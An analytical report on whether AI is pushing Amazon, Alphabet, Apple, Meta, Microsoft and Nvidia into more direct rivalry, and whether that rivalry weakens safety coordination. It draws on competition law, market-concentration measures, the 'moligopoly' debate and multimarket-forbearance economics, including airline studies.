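# Whether AI is making the large technology platforms compete more directly, and what that does to their cooperation on safety

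## The claim, and what would show it to be true

Amazon began as an online retailer and later built Amazon Web Services, a cloud computing business that rents processing power and storage to other companies. On 1 December 2026 it released Ergo, an AI model for writing software and carrying out long office tasks with little supervision. Ergo is open-weight, meaning anyone may download its weights (the numbers produced by training) and run it on their own machines. Until then, Amazon had mostly hosted other companies' models on its cloud, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Enters the Open Model Race With Ergo*. In its announcement, Amazon (2026) compared Ergo's test scores with those of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose main business is building such models.

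A year before Ergo, Amazon was already trying to be more than a cheap place to run other companies' models, according to Axios' *Amazon debuts Nova Forge and next-gen chips* (2025), and it was selling its own family of models, called Nova. Shivam's *AI in 2026* (2026) describes a year in which one technology company after another moved outside the business that made it large.

This report is mostly about the platforms, the large technology companies that had an established core business before AI models became products in their own right. Alphabet, the parent of Google, makes its money mainly from search advertising. Apple sells phones and other devices, Meta sells advertising on its social networks, and Microsoft sells office software, the Windows operating system and cloud computing. Amazon runs an online store and sells cloud computing. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI runs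 on, is grouped with them on questions about chips. The platforms now operate alongside AI laboratories, whose main business is building frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. The best known laboratories are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude.

A common argument about these companies runs from their markets to their conduct on safety. It contains two propositions:

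- **A.** AI has increased the overlap between the companies, and with it their rivalry.
- **B.** Greater rivalry makes companies less willing to coordinate on safety.

AI could be making the large platforms compete more directly without making them cooperate less on safety. A list of product launches therefore doesn't establish that they won't cooperate, though people often treat it as if it did. Airlines compete for the same passengers and still report near-misses to shared databases, because a crash at one airline frightens the customers of all of them. If an accident with one company's model would bring regulation or public distrust on every developer, then even fierce competitors have a reason to help one another avoid it.

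B could also be true and A false. Suppose competition does make developers less cooperative, but the platforms' moves into each other's businesses have won few customers, or the platforms have been competing just as hard all along. Any reluctance to agree on safety would then need another cause, such as competition law, politics, or disagreement about how dangerous the models are.

### Overlap and rivalry

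Two products are substitutes if a price cut on one takes customers away from the other. They are complements if a price cut on one brings customers to the other, as when cheaper printers increase ink sales.

Amazon's Ergo model is both a complement to Anthropic's products and a substitute for them. Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model* reports that Ergo works with OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, tools through which a programmer hands tasks to a model. Ergo makes Claude Code more useful, but a programmer who runs Ergo there is using it in place of the Claude model that would otherwise have done the work.

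The same mixture appears at Amazon. Its cloud has carried OpenAI's open-weight models since August 2025 (Amazon, *OpenAI open weight models available today on AWS*). When a cloud customer picks OpenAI's model over Ergo, Amazon's model business loses that customer but its cloud business does not. Peter DeSantis, who runs Amazon's models and chips, said at Ergo's launch that the company would tune its partners' models, as well as its own, to its newest chip (Millward, 2026, *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*).

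The AI business can be split into layers. At the bottom are the chips used to train and run models, followed by the cloud services that rent out those chips, the models themselves, the applications that use them, such as a coding tool or an assistant inside office software, and the devices and other routes by which all this reaches users. Two companies can compete at one layer and be supplier and customer at another. For example, Apple and Google compete in phones, but in January 2026 Apple announced that it would build its future models on Google's Gemini, which Shivam counts among the year's notable strategic shifts.

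Overlap is how much two companies operate in the same markets. Product lists are enough to establish it, and most of Shivam's evidence is of this kind: Google offers its chips to outside customers, Microsoft builds its own models, OpenAI plans a consumer device, and Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face, the site where developers share models.

Rivalry is the degree to which a company makes its choices on price, quality and investment in response to the risk of losing customers to another company. Two companies' activities can overlap without rivalry between them. Apple and Nvidia both design chips that run AI, but Apple puts its chips into its own devices, so a cloud company unhappy with Nvidia's prices cannot buy Apple's instead. Rivalry can also exist before any overlap. A company that expects a large company in a neighbouring market to enter its own may cut prices or speed up its research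 before the other company has sold anything there.

Economists have a measure that gets closer to rivalry than a product list does. The diversion ratio from company i to company j is the fraction of the customers lost by i, after i raises its price, who go to j:

diversion ratio = customers who move from i to j ÷ all customers whom i loses

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that Anthropic raised its prices and lost 100 business customers, of whom 60 went to OpenAI and 5 to Amazon's Ergo. The diversion ratio would be 0.60 for OpenAI and 0.05 for Amazon. OpenAI would be a much closer rival to Anthropic than Amazon would, even though all three sell models in the same market.

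Evidence for the rivalry half of A would have to show reactions, such as customers switching, a company cutting prices because a competitor did, or a company raising its budget because a competitor's product improved. It would also have to show that AI caused the change, which requires some idea of how hard the same companies competed before. Product launches alone, however many there are, support only the overlap half.

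### Counting competitors

To measure a company's market share, one must first define the market. In competition law, the relevant market is the set of products that customers treat as substitutes. *Where Markets Meet Their Boundaries* (Crowell & Moring, 2024) gives the European Union's similar definition, which covers all products that customers regard as interchangeable. The European Commission (2024) says that defining the market serves to identify the actual competitors that can constrain a company's commercial decisions, which is close to identifying where rivalry exists.

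Authorities often approach the question by imagining that a single company sells every product in a proposed market and permanently raises the price by 5 or 10 per cent. If the increase would lose money because too many customers would leave, the proposed market is too narrow, and the authority adds the next-closest substitute and repeats the test.

Which models Amazon's Ergo competes with depends on how the market is defined. If open-weight models are a separate market, Ergo's competitors are models such as Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the open-weight models of Meta and France's Mistral. If businesses would readily move to closed models, which a customer can use only through a hosted service, then OpenAI and Anthropic belong in the market as well. Amazon's own test results are mixed evidence on whether the closed models are close substitutes. On DeepSWE, a public test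 of programming ability, Ergo scored 74.2, slightly ahead of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 (71.3) and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (71.2). On Amazon's internal software engineering test, whose tasks the company kept out of Ergo's training data, Ergo scored 65.4 against 85.3 for Opus 5.5 and 80.8 for GPT-6 Astra. A buyer with routine work might see all three models as interchangeable, while a buyer with harder work might see only Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra that way. Amazon ran these tests itself, and scores are weaker evidence than what customers do when prices change.

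Free products are harder still, because the thought experiment has no price to raise. A search engine serves both users and advertisers, but only the advertisers pay. The European notice (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024) has separate sections on such multi-sided platforms and on digital ecosystems, where customers buy into a group of connected products.

A company's market share is its percentage of the sales in the relevant market. For AI models, even the unit of measurement is debatable. A share of revenue from hosted use would leave out the businesses that download Ergo and run it on their own hardware.

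The usual summary of market shares is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, which is the sum of the squared percentage shares of all companies in the market:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A market split equally among four companies scores 4 × 25² = 2,500, and one split equally among five scores 5 × 20² = 2,000. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000. Squaring gives large companies more weight, so a market with one company at 50 per cent and five at 10 per cent each scores 3,000, although it has more sellers than either of the equal markets.

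In the United States, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission use the index to decide which mergers to presume illegal. Under their 2010 guidelines, they presumed a merger illegal if it left the index above 2,500 and raised it by more than 200. Their 2023 guidelines lowered both thresholds, the first to 1,800 (Congressional Research Service, 2024). A market of four equal companies has an index of exactly 2,500, the old threshold, and a market of five has an index of 2,000, which is between the old threshold and the new one.

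If two of six equal companies merge, the index rises by about 556, from about 1,667 to about 2,222. The presumption would apply to that merger under the 2023 guidelines but not under the 2010 ones. The 2023 guidelines were still in use in autumn 2026, when Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) relied on them to explain the rules for mergers with failing companies.

Concentration and rivalry can rise together, so a high or rising index is not enough to show that competition is weak or declining. Suppose five equal sellers of AI models keep their customers through habit or long contracts. The index is 2,000 and rivalry is mild. Then switching becomes easy, perhaps because a business can replace one model with another by changing a few lines of code. The sellers cut prices and spend more on each new model. One of them cannot pay for its next training run and leaves the market, and the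 other four end up with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent. The index has risen to 3,000, but each remaining seller is at greater risk of losing customers to the others than it was at the start.

If two of the original five merged, with no change in how easily customers switch, the shares would become 40, 20, 20 and 20, and the index would be 2,800. That is nearly the same reading as in the previous example, but with fewer sellers and less pressure on each of them. The reverse error is possible too. If a platform enters a market and wins a few customers from the leader, the index falls a little, perhaps without anyone changing a price. So the index is useful for A only together with an explanation of why it moved.

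### What companies could agree on

Safety coordination covers any arrangement in which competing developers align their safety practices. The forms differ enormously in what they ask of a participant. From cheap to expensive, roughly:

1. **Sharing incident reports.** A company tells the others when a model has done something dangerous, or when somebody has found a way around its safeguards. This costs staff time and some embarrassment.
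2. **Common standards.** Developers adopt the same methods for measuring a danger, protecting model weights or reporting test results. Each gives up some freedom to do things its own way and pays for the changes.
3. **Testing each other's models.** A company lets a competitor search its model for dangerous behaviour, possibly before release. The competitor learns what the model can do and where it fails, and may want to publish the failures.
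4. **Shared release thresholds.** Developers agree that none of them will release a model above a certain level of danger until particular safeguards are in place. A participant may have to hold back a finished product. For open-weight models the moment of release matters more, since a developer cannot recall weights that others have downloaded.
5. **A joint slowdown.** Developers hold the pace of capability work to the speed at which safety work advances. A participant may give up a lead, along with the revenue and investment that come with it.

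The order isn't strict, since a demanding security standard may well cost more than a short round of testing. But it does show why B may be true of some forms of cooperation and false of others.

Suppose a safety measure delays a product by t months, the product would have brought in V dollars a month, and a fraction d of that revenue goes to a competitor who did not wait. The company that waited loses about d × V × t to that competitor. Sharing an incident report delays nothing, so rivalry matters only to the extent that the report itself helps a competitor. A release threshold or a slowdown does cause a delay, and rivalry increases the loss by raising d. With 100 million dollars a month at stake and a delay of three months, the loss is 15 million dollars if 5 per cent of the revenue moves and 120 million if 40 per cent does.

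For the expensive forms, that looks like a strong argument for B, but d depends on who else waits. If all the close competitors delay together, customers have nowhere better to go and d falls towards zero. Stronger rivalry means a company loses more by waiting alone, which makes an agreement to wait together more valuable but also increases the reward for breaking it. Which effect is larger probably depends a good deal on whether the companies can check what the others are doing.

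Counting agreements would be a poor test of B. The models have become more capable while the companies' markets have converged, and growing danger is a reason to cooperate, so the number of agreements could rise even if rivalry was holding it down. It would be stronger evidence for B if close competitors cooperated less than distant ones at the same date, or if companies kept up the kinds of cooperation that demand little of them and abandoned the more demanding kinds as competition between them increased.

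B is also narrower than the question of whether the models are safe, because a company can be careful on its own. PYMNTS reported that Anthropic "hit the brakes on its next model" in the week of Ergo's release, but a step like that counts as coordination only if a competitor committed to do the same. The absence of an agreement is ambiguous too. Companies may decline to sign because they fear losing customers, or they may be willing to sign but have lawyers who tell them that a pact between competitors to delay their products is illegal.

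## Separate monopolies or hidden rivals: the dispute before generative AI, 2011 to 2021

In October 2011, *The Great Tech War Of 2012*, an article by the technology writer Farhad Manjoo (2011) in the magazine Fast Company, described Amazon, Apple, Facebook (now Meta) and Google as "on the verge of war". In a passage reprinted by the blog Afflictor, Manjoo predicted that the four companies would increasingly collide over the next two years in phones, tablets, apps and social networking.

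Some of the companies already competed directly. Google and Apple both sold phones, and Facebook and Amazon both handled online payments, according to a radio item that KIOS (2011) carried that November. Manjoo said in the same item that the four were aiming their new products at television, books, banking and much of the rest of the economy, as well as at each other. So some of the overlap may have been a by-product of their expansion into so many markets.

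The war metaphor was still in use a year later, when The Economist's cover showed four giant squid, one for each company, fighting one another (Linux Journal's *Leaving the Land of the Giants* describes the cover).

Competition authorities were describing the same companies as monopolists. Nicolas Petit, a law professor then at the University of Liège, started from this mismatch in *Technology Giants, the “Moligopoly” Hypothesis and Holistic Competition* (2016). He contrasted Manjoo's article with one from 2010 in which Tim Wu, another law professor, called the period an age of monopolies. The authorities mostly agreed with Wu. The European Commission had found in 2004 that Microsoft held over 90 per cent of the market for PC operating systems, and staff at the US Federal Trade Commission concluded in 2012 that Google had monopoly power in search and search advertising.

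### Petit's "moligopoly"

Petit's answer was that both descriptions could be true. He coined the word "moligopoly" for a company that is a monopolist in one product and an oligopolist, meaning one of a few strong competitors, in others. He applied it to Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Each company has a core product in which it faces little competition, such as search for Google or online retail for Amazon.
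2. None of them can count on keeping it. New technology ruined Kodak and Nokia, and Google itself took search from companies that were there first.
3. Each therefore spends heavily on looking for its next important product outside the core. Often it goes after people who currently buy nothing, because the existing products are too expensive or too complicated. Petit calls this competing "against the non-consumption", a phrase he takes from the business professor Clayton Christensen.
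4. Nobody knows which new product will matter, so when one company enters a field the others copy it as insurance. All five tried at some point to develop a phone.
5. They end up meeting constantly in new and peripheral markets while hardly ever attacking each other's core. Petit gives one exception, Microsoft's search engine Bing.

AI was already one of those fields. Petit wrote in 2016 of "a real war" to build AI capabilities, and listed an AI start-up that each of the five had recently bought, such as Google's DeepMind. But AI was then one of several investments, alongside self-driving cars, virtual reality and space travel.

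Petit took evidence from the annual reports that American listed companies must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which list the risks to the business. In their reports for 2012 to 2015, Google, Amazon and Microsoft put "intense competition" first every year. Apple put it second, behind the state of the world economy, and Facebook put it fifth. Petit thought these reports more trustworthy than what companies tell competition authorities, because a company has no reason to exaggerate its difficulties to investors and is liable if it misleads them.

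But shareholders can also sue over a risk that the company left out, so a cautious lawyer will list competition whether or not executives worry about it. In *Recalibrating Competition Law*, Giorgio Monti, another competition lawyer, suggested checking whether the filings of 3M, a manufacturer that had admitted in court to holding a monopoly, read any differently. He also pointed out that a company active in many markets can face real pressure in most of them and none in the one it dominates. A line about "intense competition" doesn't show which market the company had in mind.

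Petit did make one comparison that supports his argument, of how companies used the word "disruption" in their reports. General Electric, Starbucks and Walmart used it for things like currency swings, supply problems and cyberattacks, while Google, Microsoft and Facebook used it for new technology, in the part of the report that deals with competition. Monti's other example, large drug companies, is harder to answer. They also depend on a few protected products for their income while competing to develop new ones, so the pattern may not be specific to technology companies.

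Research budgets are better evidence than risk lists, because companies have to spend money on research. In 2014 Facebook spent about 21 per cent of its revenue on research and development, Google 14, Microsoft 13, Amazon 10 and Apple 3. Petit noted that Google, Microsoft and Facebook were spending at the same rate as the pharmaceutical industry. These figures fit his theory well for all the companies except Apple. They don't show that the companies were spending because of each other, since a company afraid of an unknown start-up would do the same.

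Petit also argued that the companies compete for engineers, but a case in his own paper complicates that claim. The US Department of Justice had prosecuted a group of technology companies for agreeing not to recruit each other's engineers. The group included even Google and Apple, which were selling rival phone systems by the time of Manjoo's article.

### What followed for competition policy

In the 2016 paper, Petit proposed a screening test. Before investigating a company's core product, an authority would ask whether the company was diversifying, spending on research and supporting outside developers. If it was, and it faced fierce rivalry in other markets, the authority would not investigate. For example, Petit would have dropped a complaint about Amazon's dominance in online bookselling if Amazon faced fierce competition in areas such as cloud computing, delivery drones and AI.

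Petit applied the test to the five companies, using cut-offs he admitted were arbitrary, and classified Google, Amazon and Microsoft as diversified and experimental, but not Apple or Facebook. So even on his account, the "war" involved some of the companies much more than others.

Petit's 2020 book, *Big Tech & the Digital Economy*, nearly reverses his 2016 policy, under which rivalry at the edges would have shielded the core from investigation. The book distinguishes markets that have tipped from those that haven't. A market tips when a product becomes more useful the more people use it, as a social network does, until nearly everyone is with one company. As Akman explains in *How do you solve a problem like Maria (or, say, Big Tech)?*, Petit thinks that a company entering a tipped market with a close substitute wastes its own money and probably society's too. He thinks useful competition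 comes from entering a market that hasn't tipped with something new. Authorities should therefore be lenient about markets that haven't tipped and strict about those that have, which means the core would get the closest attention.

Petit's strict approach would keep pressure on the monopolist's profits so that it has to keep inventing, rather than create new competitors by breaking companies up or forcing them to share data. Pınar Akman, a competition law professor who liked the theory, doubted that anyone could carry this out. Controlling a company's profits, prices or output is closer to regulating a water company than to enforcing competition law, and an authority would have to know the right level.

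Monti thought the strict half was not very strict and the lenient half was too lenient. His example was the Google Shopping case, in which the Commission objected to Google's treatment of rival price-comparison sites in its search results. Petit's test, which Monti called "pretty tough", would require proof that those sites had threatened Google's monopoly in search, and they hadn't.

The economist Richard Langlois was more convinced. *Diversification Is At The Heart Of Competition* (Langlois, 2020) contrasts these companies with late-twentieth-century conglomerates, which owned businesses that had little to do with one another. To a customer, the technology companies' businesses look just as unrelated, but they all draw on the same skill in deploying digital technology. If Langlois is right, each company could enter another's market faster than an old conglomerate could have, so these companies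 should be more likely to compete before their markets overlap.

### What The Economist counted

Petit conceded that his sources showed where competition existed but not how intense it was. In February 2021 The Economist's *The new rules of competition in the technology industry* tried to measure that intensity in 11 American technology markets with combined revenue of $1.6trn in 2020. The Economist admitted that the calculations "inevitably involved some guesswork".

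In six of the 11 markets, the second and third companies together held a third or more of sales, up from two markets in 2016. Over five years the leader's share had levelled off in app stores, business software, cloud computing and online advertising, and fallen by double digits in food delivery, ride-hailing and video-streaming.

This is decent evidence that leaders were under more pressure than the monopoly story suggested, but weaker evidence that the pressure came from the platforms. Food delivery and ride-hailing aren't the core business of any of them, and several of the fastest-growing challengers came from outside the group. Disney had signed up 95 million streaming subscribers worldwide in little over a year. Shopify, a Canadian company that runs online shops for merchants, had grown from one-seventieth of American online retail to a tenth. Companies outside the top three were meanwhile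 falling behind, so some of these markets may have become both more concentrated and more contested.

Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft earned nearly two-fifths of their revenue in areas where their businesses overlapped, up from a fifth in 2015.

The share had roughly doubled before ChatGPT existed, which makes it harder to credit AI with the change. Later figures would support the claim that AI increased the overlap only if they showed the overlap growing faster than before, or spreading to markets that the companies had previously left to each other.

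The cores were still very large. In 2020 online advertising brought in 80 per cent of Alphabet's revenue and 98 per cent of Facebook's. Devices brought in 80 per cent of Apple's. Amazon got 72 per cent from online retail, down from 87 in 2015, with a tenth of its sales now coming from the cloud and 6 per cent from advertising. Alphabet's advertising share had fallen by ten percentage points since 2015, and Apple's revenue share from services had doubled to 20 per cent. Microsoft still relied on business software for a large part of its revenue. (Profits could look different: Amazon made most of its profit in the cloud.)

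### The line around advertising

It may seem odd that two-fifths of revenue could overlap when the companies were this dependent on their cores. Part of the answer is that the overlap figure depends heavily on where one draws the market lines. Take two invented companies, Arden and Brook, each with revenue of $100bn:

| Revenue, $bn | Arden | Brook |
|---|---|---|
| Search advertising | 80 | 0 |
| Social-network advertising | 0 | 90 |
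| Cloud computing | 15 | 5 |
| Phones | 5 | 0 |
| Headsets | 0 | 5 |

If online advertising counts as one area, the two companies overlap in advertising and in the cloud, and the overlapping revenue is 80 + 90 + 15 + 5 = $190bn out of $200bn, or 95 per cent. If search advertising and social-network advertising count as separate areas, the companies overlap only in the cloud, and the overlapping revenue is $20bn, or 10 per cent. The difference comes entirely from how the areas are defined, since the companies' customers are the same in both calculations.

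Which definition is better depends on what advertisers would do if Arden raised its prices. A plumber who pays to appear when somebody searches for "burst pipe" would get little from an advert between holiday photographs on Brook. A clothing brand might quickly move half its budget there. The diversion ratio would settle the matter, but it can't be calculated from a revenue table.

How business areas are defined matters just as much for the real companies. If online advertising counts as one area, 98 per cent of Facebook's revenue overlaps with Alphabet's, but the overlap could shrink to very little if search and social media are counted separately. The Economist was itself unsure whether Amazon competed with Google in search, or TikTok with Facebook in social media.

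In a later summary of his theory, Petit accused authorities of the opposite error, something like gerrymandering, because any company looks dominant if its market is defined narrowly enough. He objected to the Commission's 2018 decision that Google's Android dominated the market for phone operating systems that other manufacturers can license, which excluded Apple's iOS because Apple doesn't license it. By that reasoning, he wrote, Airbus has a monopoly in double-deck aircraft, even though it competes with Boeing. He has a point, but defining a market too broadly can also mislead, by making almost any company seem to face strong competition.

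An overlap figure can also rise without any company entering a new market. Suppose that Arden's and Brook's cloud sales quadruple, to $60bn and $20bn, and nothing else changes. Under the narrow definition, the overlap rises from 10 per cent to 31 per cent ($80bn out of $260bn), although the two companies still compete in only one area. The Economist put the cloud's growth at 40 per cent a year, so such growth probably explains some of the rise from a fifth to two-fifths.

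### Skirmishes at the edges

Lina Khan, then at Columbia Law School, had been counsel to the congressional committee that investigated the large technology companies. She told The Economist that the companies were skirmishing in some areas, such as the cloud and voice assistants, but not fighting over their core businesses. She thought that calling it a fight risked overlooking how they all benefited from their collective dominance.

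Khan and Petit agreed, surprisingly, that the companies mostly left each other's core businesses alone. But Petit saw healthy competition elsewhere, while Khan saw an arrangement that suited all four or five companies. Their disagreement was part of a wider one. Marty's *Protecting the competitive process, not a competitive structure* sets Petit against a movement, named after the judge Louis Brandeis, that regards concentrated economic power as an economic and political danger in itself. That movement would not think competition over headsets and drones made up for a monopoly in search.

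There was evidence of restraint. When Satya Nadella took over Microsoft in 2014, he dropped an advertising campaign that attacked Google over privacy, and decided to stop trying to beat Google at search. Microsoft insiders told The Economist that his friendships with Google engineers had probably played a part.

Khan's description fits the cloud less well. Amazon made most of its profit there, so the cloud was hardly at the edge of its business. An investor quoted by The Economist said that Google's entry had pushed prices down, which would be rivalry by any definition. Margins across the group had also fallen (Facebook's operating margin went from 50 per cent in 2017 to under 40), but the cost of entering new businesses could explain that without any pressure from competitors.

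Apple could also hurt Facebook's core business without entering it. New iPhone privacy settings would ask users whether apps could track them across other companies' apps and websites, and Facebook's advertising depended on such tracking. Facebook took out advertisements attacking the change. Apple had no social network and seemed to have no plans for one, so a table of overlapping revenue would have shown almost no overlap between the two companies when they were fighting hardest.

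### Google's payments to Apple

The best test of Khan's view is Google's deal with Apple over search, Google's core business. Apple first built Google search into its Safari browser in 2002, without charging Google. From 2005 Google gave Apple a share of its advertising revenue to be Safari's default search engine. By 2021 the deal was central to one of three American competition cases against Google. The Economist reported that Google paid Apple between $8bn and $12bn a year, about a fifth of Apple's profits.

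That range was about right for 2020 but soon much too low. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta, ruling in the US government's search case against Google, put the company's payment to Apple for 2022 at an estimated $20bn, nearly double the 2020 payment, which he said equalled 17.5 per cent of Apple's operating profit. During the trial, an economist testifying for Google had accidentally revealed that Apple received 36 per cent of the revenue from searches made through Safari.

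The percentage matters more than the total because it shows what Apple would have given up by competing. For every dollar Google earned from a Safari search, Apple got 36 cents without running a search engine. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that Apple's own engine would have earned 60 cents on the same search, because it was worse at matching adverts to queries, and cost 30 cents to run. The remaining 30 cents would have made entry worthwhile if nobody were paying Apple, but it was less than the 36 cents Apple got from Google by staying out. Microsoft might also have paid for the default, which would have made entry less attractive too, though presumably by less than Google's offer did.

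Apple seemed to be considering entering search. It hired Google's head of search and AI, John Giannandrea, in 2018, and by 2021 people had noticed that its web crawler, the program that collects pages for a search index, was becoming more active. Petit's theory can explain Apple's absence from search without Google's payment, since a company would be foolish to attack a market that has already tipped. But if Google had been sure the market had tipped, it would have had little reason to pay so much. The size of the payment suggests that Google thought it could lose many of the searches it was paying for to Microsoft, Apple or whoever else might become the default.

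There was rivalry over search in the sense that fear of losing users drove one of Google's most expensive decisions. Apple didn't offer a competing search engine, but it was the company best placed to take away Google's search revenue. Google responded by sharing that revenue with Apple, which from then on earned more whenever Google's search business did.

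## Why meeting in many markets can soften rivalry as well as sharpen it

Google's payments gave Apple a reason to stay out of search. Two companies can also hold back without payment if each expects the other to answer an attack in one market with an attack in another. Economists call this mutual forbearance. It depends on multimarket contact, which means that the same companies compete in several markets. If forbearance is common, more overlap between the platforms could lead to less rivalry, and the first half of the argument about AI would fail.

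The idea is usually credited to the economist Corwin Edwards, who argued in *Conglomerate Bigness as a Source of Power* (1955) that a large company gains little by attacking another large company in one place, compared with what it could lose from retaliation "at many other points of contact". So large companies tend to "live and let live". A company might decline to undercut a rival's prices in the rival's home market, to make a product the rival had developed, or to challenge the rival's patents, even ones it thought invalid. Sometimes it would turn away the rival's important customers when they asked to switch. Edwards expected more of this as companies diversified, because they would meet in more places.

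Small companies got no such consideration, because a business with one product in one region can hardly hurt a diversified company. The diversified company can cut its prices in that region and lose little money.

Edwards also noticed that a company big enough to make a product itself gets good terms from suppliers even if it never does, because they have to match what it could achieve alone. Apple's 36 per cent share of Safari search revenue fits this pattern fairly well.

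By the 1970s the argument had reached American merger law. In *Conglomerate Mergers*, Areeda and Turner (1979) warned that a merger across markets might discourage price cuts by exposing companies to retaliation in more markets. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which measures concentration within a single market, would miss this effect. Eizenberg, Shilian and Blanga (2021) give an example in *Estimating the Potential Effect of Multi-Market Contact on the Intensity of Competition*: companies A and B compete in one industry, B and C compete in another, and A buys C. Concentration stays the same in each industry, but A and B now compete in both.

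### When a second market changes nothing

Edwards's reasoning has a gap, because a company that expects retaliation in every market has no reason to attack in only one. It might as well attack in all of them at once, and then its gain grows along with its loss.

Bernheim and Whinston (1990), in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, worked out when contact really does help companies to hold back. In the simplest version of the model, companies sell the same product, set prices every period, and see what the others charged. Suppose that at the monopoly price the whole market yields a profit of 1 per period, and a company with share s receives s. Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that the company puts on next period's profit compared with this period's. If everyone holds back for good, the company's profits are worth

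s + sd + sd² + … = s / (1 − d)

A company that breaks ranks charges slightly less than the others and takes the whole profit of 1, once. After that a price war drives profits to zero. So it holds back if

s / (1 − d) ≥ 1

If two equal companies have d = 0.6, holding back is worth 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 to each, compared with 1 for not holding back. If they also meet in a second, identical market, the values are 2.5 and 2. For less patient companies with d = 0.4, holding back is worth less than not holding back, at 0.83 against 1 in one market and 1.67 against 2 in two. The second market doubles both values, so it never changes the decision. According to Thomas (1998), in *Multimarket Contact and Imperfect Information*, Bernheim and Whinston called this an "irrelevance result".

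The result assumes that a company cares equally about every dollar of profit. *Multimarket Contact, Concavity and Collusion* drops that assumption. Taxes, managers' pay or trouble raising money can make each dollar matter more to a company when its profits are low, so losing two markets at once hurts more than twice as much as losing one. Meeting in several markets then always makes restraint easier, and can sustain it in every market even if it would have failed in each one separately.

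### When each company has a home market

The platforms are far from the identical case, since each had a core business that the others mostly lacked. With d still at 0.6, suppose one company has 70 per cent of a market and the other has 30 per cent (all the numbers are invented). The large company prefers to hold back, but the small one would get only 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 by holding back and 1 by attacking. Restraint fails because the small company can start a price war on its own.

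Now add a second market of equal size in which the shares are reversed:

| Markets and shares | Worth of holding back | Worth of attacking in all of them | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One market, 0.7 | 1.75 | 1 | Hold back |
| One market, 0.3 | 0.75 | 1 | Attack |
| Two markets, 0.7 and 0.3 | 2.5 | 2 | Hold back |
| Three markets, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.15 | 2.875 | 3 | Attack |

When two companies compete in two markets, each holds back in its rival's main market because it has enough to lose in its own. Bernheim and Whinston showed that this works because the threat of retaliation covers both markets at once, so a threat stronger than needed to restrain competition in one market can make up for a threat too weak to restrain it in the other.

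The last row adds a market with many other sellers, where each of the two companies holds only 15 per cent. This raises the payoff from attacking by 1 but the payoff from holding back by only 0.375, so restraint across all three markets fails. Each company would have needed 20 per cent of the new market for restraint to hold.

This illustration leaves out a good deal, including the constraints on the other sellers in the third market. At this level of patience, a company that sells in only one market needs 40 per cent of it before it will hold back. If two such companies each had 35 per cent of the third market, both would attack no matter what the first two companies did.

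The first two companies could also fight in the third market and leave each other alone in the first two, where 2.5 is still more than 2. That would look much like the skirmishing at the edges that Lina Khan described. This arrangement would be hard to sustain if the third product took customers from the other two markets, as a chatbot might if people asked it questions they used to type into a search engine.

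In practice, it matters whether each company is strong in a different market. Eizenberg and colleagues studied packaged hummus and instant coffee in Israel, where the same two companies lead both markets. They estimated how shoppers respond to prices, and used this to work out how far prices could rise above the competitive level with and without a link between the two markets. The link made little difference, which they attributed partly to the companies not having strong brands in opposite markets. They also stress that the theory shows only when restraint is possible, and that companies may still compete hard in those conditions.

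In the extreme case, each company has a share of 1 at home and 0 abroad. Holding back is again worth 2.5 and attacking 2, so each stays out of the other's market. *Collusion at the Extensive Margin* (Byford and Gans, 2014) analyses this kind of collusion, in which companies avoid entering each other's markets or territories. A revenue table would show no overlap between such companies. The Economist's finding that overlap doubled between 2015 and 2020 could therefore mean that the platforms had begun to meet often enough to restrain one another, or that an earlier habit of staying out of each other's markets was breaking down.

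### Evidence from airlines

Airlines are a good industry for economists to study forbearance in, because each route is a separate market with recorded fares and the same carriers meet on hundreds of routes.

Evans and Kessides (1994), in *Living by the "Golden Rule"*, studied fares on the 1,000 largest routes between American cities. They followed each route over time as its carriers' overlap elsewhere changed, which removed the influence of the route's permanent features, such as its length. Fares were higher on routes whose carriers also competed with each other on many other routes. They judged the effect to be large as well as statistically significant, and thought it supported what people in the industry said about carriers treating each other as they wished to be treated.

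One weakness of this design is that something temporary, such as a boom in one city, could both raise fares and draw in the big carriers that meet on many routes. In *Does Multimarket Contact Facilitate Tacit Collusion?*, Ciliberto and Williams addressed this by using only the differences in contact that airport gates could explain. A carrier with many gates at both ends of a route is more likely to fly it, but gate leases change slowly, so they are unlikely to reflect a passing boom. In data on 17 carriers and 6,366 markets from 2006 to 2008, they found a stronger link between contact and fares with this method than without it.

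They then estimated how far each pair of carriers took the other's profits into account when setting fares. Delta and Alaska, which met in 35 markets in the second quarter of 2007, didn't cooperate at all, while Delta and US Airways, which met in 1,150, cooperated almost perfectly. Extra contact increased cooperation at low and moderate levels but made very little difference beyond that. Pairs with more contact also charged more similar fares and changed them less. An economist who assumed that the carriers were competing normally would have mistaken some of their profit for cost and estimated their marginal costs 40 per cent higher than this model did.

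High fares on such routes may not reflect restraint. Arie, Markovich and Varela (2012), in *The Competitive Effect of Multimarket Contact*, showed that contact can change how much a company sells in a market by up to half without collusion, because the company's best choice in one market depends on what happens in others. A later version, *On the Competitive Effects of Multimarket Contact*, puts the effect on a company's prices at up to 20 per cent. This is a serious objection to inferring forbearance from a correlation between contact and fares. It is a weaker objection to the comparison of carrier pairs, though that comparison depends on Ciliberto and Williams having modelled demand correctly.

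The airline results are encouraging evidence that forbearance exists, but weak evidence of how much to expect among the platforms. Airlines sell similar seats and can change a fare quickly in response to a competitor, while platforms sell very different products and commit money to them years ahead. There is also no way to convert 35 airline routes into a number of technology markets, since cloud computing alone is worth more than a great many routes.

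### When a competitor can't see the attack

The simple model assumes that every company sees every price. If a company can't see its competitors' prices, it can't tell whether its sales fell because a competitor secretly offered a discount or because customers bought less that month. To deter secret discounts, companies must sometimes start a price war after sales fall, even when nobody has offered one.

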